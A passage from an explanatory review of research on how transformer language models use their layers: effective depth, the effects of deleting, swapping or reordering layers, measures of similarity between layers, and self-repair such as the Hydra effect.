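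By contrast, small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on generated mathematics problems used deeper layers for later steps, at least in the few examples the researchers inspected. The models used still more of their depth when the training loss counted only the answer, not the question. On one type of problem, tested at lengths greater than those in training, this change raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. Standard transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for longer calculations, and what they have to predict during training affects whether they do.

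### The same work in smaller steps

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 openly available base models and found that deeper models generally performed better, even after controlling for other aspects of size. The extra layers might perform new kinds of computation, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of depths, they trained a linear function to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. If it did the smaller model's work first and something new afterwards, its later layers should have been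 hard to predict, and most of the good matches should have been in its earlier layers.

That inference is stronger than the evidence. A linear function can predict most of a vector and still miss a small part that determines the answer, as in the earlier toy example, where a small turn changes the top token. The larger model also answers questions that the smaller one can't, so it must compute something different, even if most of its residual stream is predictable. But the experiment does suggest why deleting one layer often does little harm, even if the model uses every layer. Each layer may make only a small change to the residual stream.

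### Effective depth in larger and better-trained models

Larger models might still use a bigger share of their layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, examined this in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth in three ways:

- the depth at which updates switch from cancelling the stream to strengthening it, measured by cosine similarity
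- the depth at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the depth at which the lens's five most probable tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table shows each estimate as a share of all layers, for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Update direction | Lens divergence | Lens overlap |
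|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The share based on update direction stays between 0.69 and 0.75, so larger models have more effective layers but don't use a larger share of their depth by this measure. The shares based on the lens are slightly higher in the larger models.

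Hu and colleagues conclude that the models underuse their depth, but the size of the unused part depends heavily on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the unused part is the last 17 of 64 layers when measured by update direction, but only the last 3 when measured by lens overlap. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially those based on the lens. One small model's effective depth, measured by lens divergence, is 24 layers on competition problems but 1 on GSM8K.

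Training a model to write long chains of reasoning didn't make it use more of its depth either. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched direction at layer 42, while the instruction-tuned model of the same size switched at layer 46. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they write more steps, not because they compute more per token. Task difficulty had no consistent effect. In the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, the switch came at layer 27 on HellaSwag, 32 on GSM8K and 30 on AIME24, whose competition problems are much harder than GSM8K's.

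Effective depth, measured this way, is a poor guide to which layers can be removed from a model. Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 alone from Qwen-2.5-7B eliminated most of its mathematical accuracy. Yet the instruction-tuned version's updates switch direction at layer 20 on GSM8K, so layer 23 counts only as refinement by this measure. An update that strengthens what the residual stream already contains can still be essential to the answer.

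### Swapping and shuffling layers

If a layer did nothing, moving it would be as harmless as deleting it. Two adjacent layers normally produce

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and after a swap they produce

x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x))

Both sums contain an update from each layer, but each layer's input differs between the two sums. If neither layer depends much on the other's update, both sums are close to x + f₁(x) + f₂(x). Deleting either layer removes its update.

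Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both changes at every depth in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that, without healing, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, measured as the share of tokens for which the most probable next token stayed the same. The range can't include the first layer, since deleting or moving it was catastrophic.

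Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less damage than deleting one of them. This is good evidence that the middle layers are not idle, since a layer still helps when it is out of order. It also suggests that neighbouring layers work fairly independently.

Generated text can change substantially even when 72% of token predictions stay the same. If each token independently had a 72% chance of staying the same, only about 0.1% of 20-token passages would be unchanged (0.72²⁰), compared with 36% at a 95% chance. Many of the changed tokens may be acceptable alternatives, so these figures don't measure how often the text is wrong.

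Lad and colleagues suggest that the additions to the residual stream let training build many short paths that work like an ensemble, in which several members vote on the next token and no single vote decides it. They also propose that every model processes text in four stages, and give some evidence for each:

1. **Detokenisation.** The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names. Attention focuses on the nearest tokens here, and deletion is most harmful.
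2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features of the text's meaning. In earlier studies, probes improved quickly over these layers, but a lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** Layers after the middle turn those features into candidates for the next token. Neurons that raise the probabilities of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth.
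4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probabilities of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and deletion becomes harmful again.

The boundaries between the stages are fuzzy, as Lad and colleagues stress, and the stages describe averages over many kinds of token. The voting idea has some direct support: in GPT-2 XL, probes that used several of the neurons thought to vote predicted whether the next token would be "ing" better than probes that used any one of them. If late layers do vote, each contributes to the outcome, but removing one should rarely change it, while removing many should.

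In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged longer runs of middle layers, mainly in Llama-2-7B, without further training. They scaled each test so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1, then compared the median score across tests.

| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order | among the two least harmful |
| Parallel, with repeated passes | among the two least harmful |
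| Reverse order | worse than random order |
| Parallel, one pass | worse than reverse order |
| Deletion | worse than parallel |
| Replacement by copies of the centre layer | worst |

In the parallel version, all the middle layers receive the same input, and the model averages their outputs. If M layers each output x + fᵢ(x), the average is x + (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x), so with ten layers each update has a tenth of its usual strength. This may explain why repeated passes helped and why the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers. Running the layers in parallel still worked better than deleting them, so many middle layers can contribute something useful without first receiving updates from neighbouring layers.

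If all the middle layers did the same work, replacing them with copies of one would change nothing, so the failure of the copies is evidence against full duplication. Some layers may still do similar work, since the replacement used only the centre layer. Sun, Pickett and colleagues also found that applying the same update repeatedly pushed the residual stream away from the states that later layers normally receive, so some of the damage may come from this drift rather than from the missing layers.

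Order mattered more for some tasks than for others. Scores on GSM8K and the ARC science questions fell fastest under most of the changes, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, held up better. In one example, the parallel model set up a word problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, as models did after deletion. Compared with choosing a plausible sentence, mathematics seems to depend more on a sequence of updates that build on one another. Csordás and colleagues found that models don't use deeper layers for harder mathematics. This may seem to conflict with the need for a sequence, but both can be true if the sequence takes about the same number of layers for easy and hard problems.

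### Different tests make different layers look redundant

If redundancy were a property of the layer itself, different tests should identify the same layers as redundant. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose layers to delete from three 8-billion-parameter models using either perplexity on web text or a score based on the likelihoods of answers to common-sense questions. They used seven search methods with each criterion, removed seven or nine layers, and didn't heal the models.

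The layers removed using the perplexity criterion were mostly consecutive and in the middle to late part of the stack, while those removed using the question criterion were more scattered. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with nine layers removed, chosen by the simplest search method. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over six multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score a little under 40%.

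| Layers chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Answers to questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The last model can hardly predict text but answers almost as many questions as the one above it. Judged by accuracy alone, the two sets of nine layers look equally dispensable. This is a clear case of the fourth explanation, because one of the deletions destroyed something the tests didn't require.

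Kim and colleagues changed the criterion and the texts together, so they can't tell which of the two mattered. They state in their subtitle that calibration (the choice of criterion and texts) matters more than search. That holds for perplexity but not for average accuracy, which shifted by up to 5.8 points with the criterion and up to 7.5 with the search method.

When the seven search methods used perplexity to choose seven of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers to remove, they chose 19 different layers in total, and no layer appeared in all seven sets. Two sets typically had only three or four layers in common. Yet six of the seven shortened models had similar average perplexities, between 22.9 and 25.9. This suggests that many layers contribute a little and that a model can lose several different combinations with similar effects on perplexity. If seven particular layers were idle, every good search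 should have found them. The sets overlapped more for Llama-3.1-8B, where two sets typically shared five or six layers.

### Patterns in different model families

The pattern of similarity between layers also varies between models. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine similarity between the residual streams at every pair of depths. Similarity was mostly confined to nearby layers in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, but extended across much of the stack in Qwen models. They recommend deleting neighbouring layers in the first three and spreading the deletions out in Qwen.

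*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare layers in thirteen models. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same texts relative to one another. Counting a pair of layers as similar if its CKA was at least 0.8, the paper found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones, mostly because there are many more non-adjacent pairs. A 36-layer model has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 non-adjacent pairs, 17 times as many. In Qwen3-4B, 32 of the 35 adjacent pairs were similar (91%), compared with 114 of the 595 non-adjacent pairs (19%).

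Converting both papers' figures to comparable averages and shares shows that they rank the model families in opposite order.

| Model | Average cosine similarity, all pairs (Yun and colleagues) | Non-adjacent pairs with high CKA (Usama and Jung) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 21% |

Distant layers are more alike in Qwen than in Llama by cosine similarity, but less alike by CKA. One possible reason is that CKA subtracts the average vector at each layer before comparing. If Qwen's vectors contain a large component that is the same for every text, it would raise the cosine similarity but not the CKA. So the model families differ, but which one has more widespread redundancy depends on the measure.

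Neither measure shows that two layers perform the same function, because both compare the accumulated residual stream rather than each layer's update to it. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but Usama and Jung treat similar layers as functionally equivalent.

Choosing layers by testing deletions directly also works better than choosing them by similarity. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B and no healing, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 63.4 when researchers chose the layers by Block Influence and 27.9 when they used the method of Yun and colleagues. Kim and colleagues got 13.1 by removing one layer at a time according to its measured effect on web-text perplexity. The intact model scored 6.2 in both studies.

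### When later layers compensate

Compensation is the only explanation in which the intact model relies on a layer, yet deleting that layer does little harm. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They tested it on 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct next word is "baseball".

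The researchers measured two effects of each attention or feed-forward part. The direct effect is what the part's own update contributes to the top token's score in the final step. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the part's output with one from a different prompt and let all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because the replacement removes the part's contribution and may also disrupt the layers above.

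To find out why, they remeasured the direct effects of all the later parts after the replacement. When they disabled the attention part of layer 18 in one example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later feed-forward parts that normally lower the score of the top token also lowered it less after the replacement.

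At middle depths, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If an attention part contributed 10 points to the score of "baseball", disabling it would lower the final score by only about 3. Each change's share of the response varied with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the feed-forward parts.

Earlier work had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 and suggested that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes backups useful. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would also make backups useful, but they didn't test this.

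Later work by Rushing and Nanda attributes self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). To see how normalisation can contribute, suppose the residual stream is (6, 8) and only the first number supports the right token. The vector's length is 10, so dividing by the length turns the first number into 0.6. Now delete a layer that had added (2, 1). The stream becomes (4, 7), its length falls to 8.06, and the first number becomes 0.50 after division. If the model still divided by 10, it would be 0.40. The shorter length therefore makes up for about half of the loss, even though no other layer has changed its output.

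*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also argues that the later parts act as counterweights, opposing earlier parts all the time in the intact model, rather than responding to damage as such. If one part adds 10 to a score and a later part always subtracts half of whatever the first one added, the final contribution is 5, and disabling the first part lowers the score by 5 rather than 10. This looks like 50% repair, but the later part never took over any work. In the GPT-2 task with the known backup heads, the paper reports that all seven heads that followed its predicted relation were counterweights.

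The experiments on self-repair don't show that self-repair is why models can lose a quarter of their layers. McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention or feed-forward part at a time and measured only the model's prediction of the next token in a factual prompt. A large deletion may also remove the layers that would have compensated. If so, deleting layers together should do more damage than the sum of deleting each alone, and Su and colleagues found this when they deleted nearby layers without repairing the model afterward. But the same pattern would appear if each deletion only made the remaining layers' input less like what they received in training.

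### What a deletion can show

A deletion experiment shows whether the shortened model can pass a particular test, but not whether the intact model uses the deleted layer on that test. In the third row of the table at the start of this section, the intact model's whole lead comes from P, yet deleting P doesn't reduce that lead. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network's more important parts may be more likely to have this kind of protection against deletion.

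The result also applies only to the particular set of layers removed. A layer that a model can lose on its own may become essential once a neighbouring layer is also removed. The claim "layer 25 is redundant" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test used, which other layers were removed and how much healing followed.

A collapse in score after deletion is also ambiguous, because deleting a layer changes the input to every later layer. The missing layer may have done the relevant work, or the remaining layers may be unable to use what they now receive. The first layer is the clearest example, since deleting it ruins almost everything even though it doesn't contain all the model's knowledge. Lad and colleagues think it acts as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, and that without it the later layers receive input unlike anything in their training. Similarly,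 the sharp losses in mathematics after removing one layer don't prove that the layer does arithmetic.

Other interventions, such as the linear patches described earlier, can narrow down the cause. Replacing an update with its average over many texts, instead of removing it, keeps the input to later layers closer to normal. In a still more selective test, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input to a single later layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama-3.1-70B, they found a few layer pairs, some far apart, in which the later layer's effect on future tokens depends directly on the earlier layer. Deleting a layer breaks all such connections at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.
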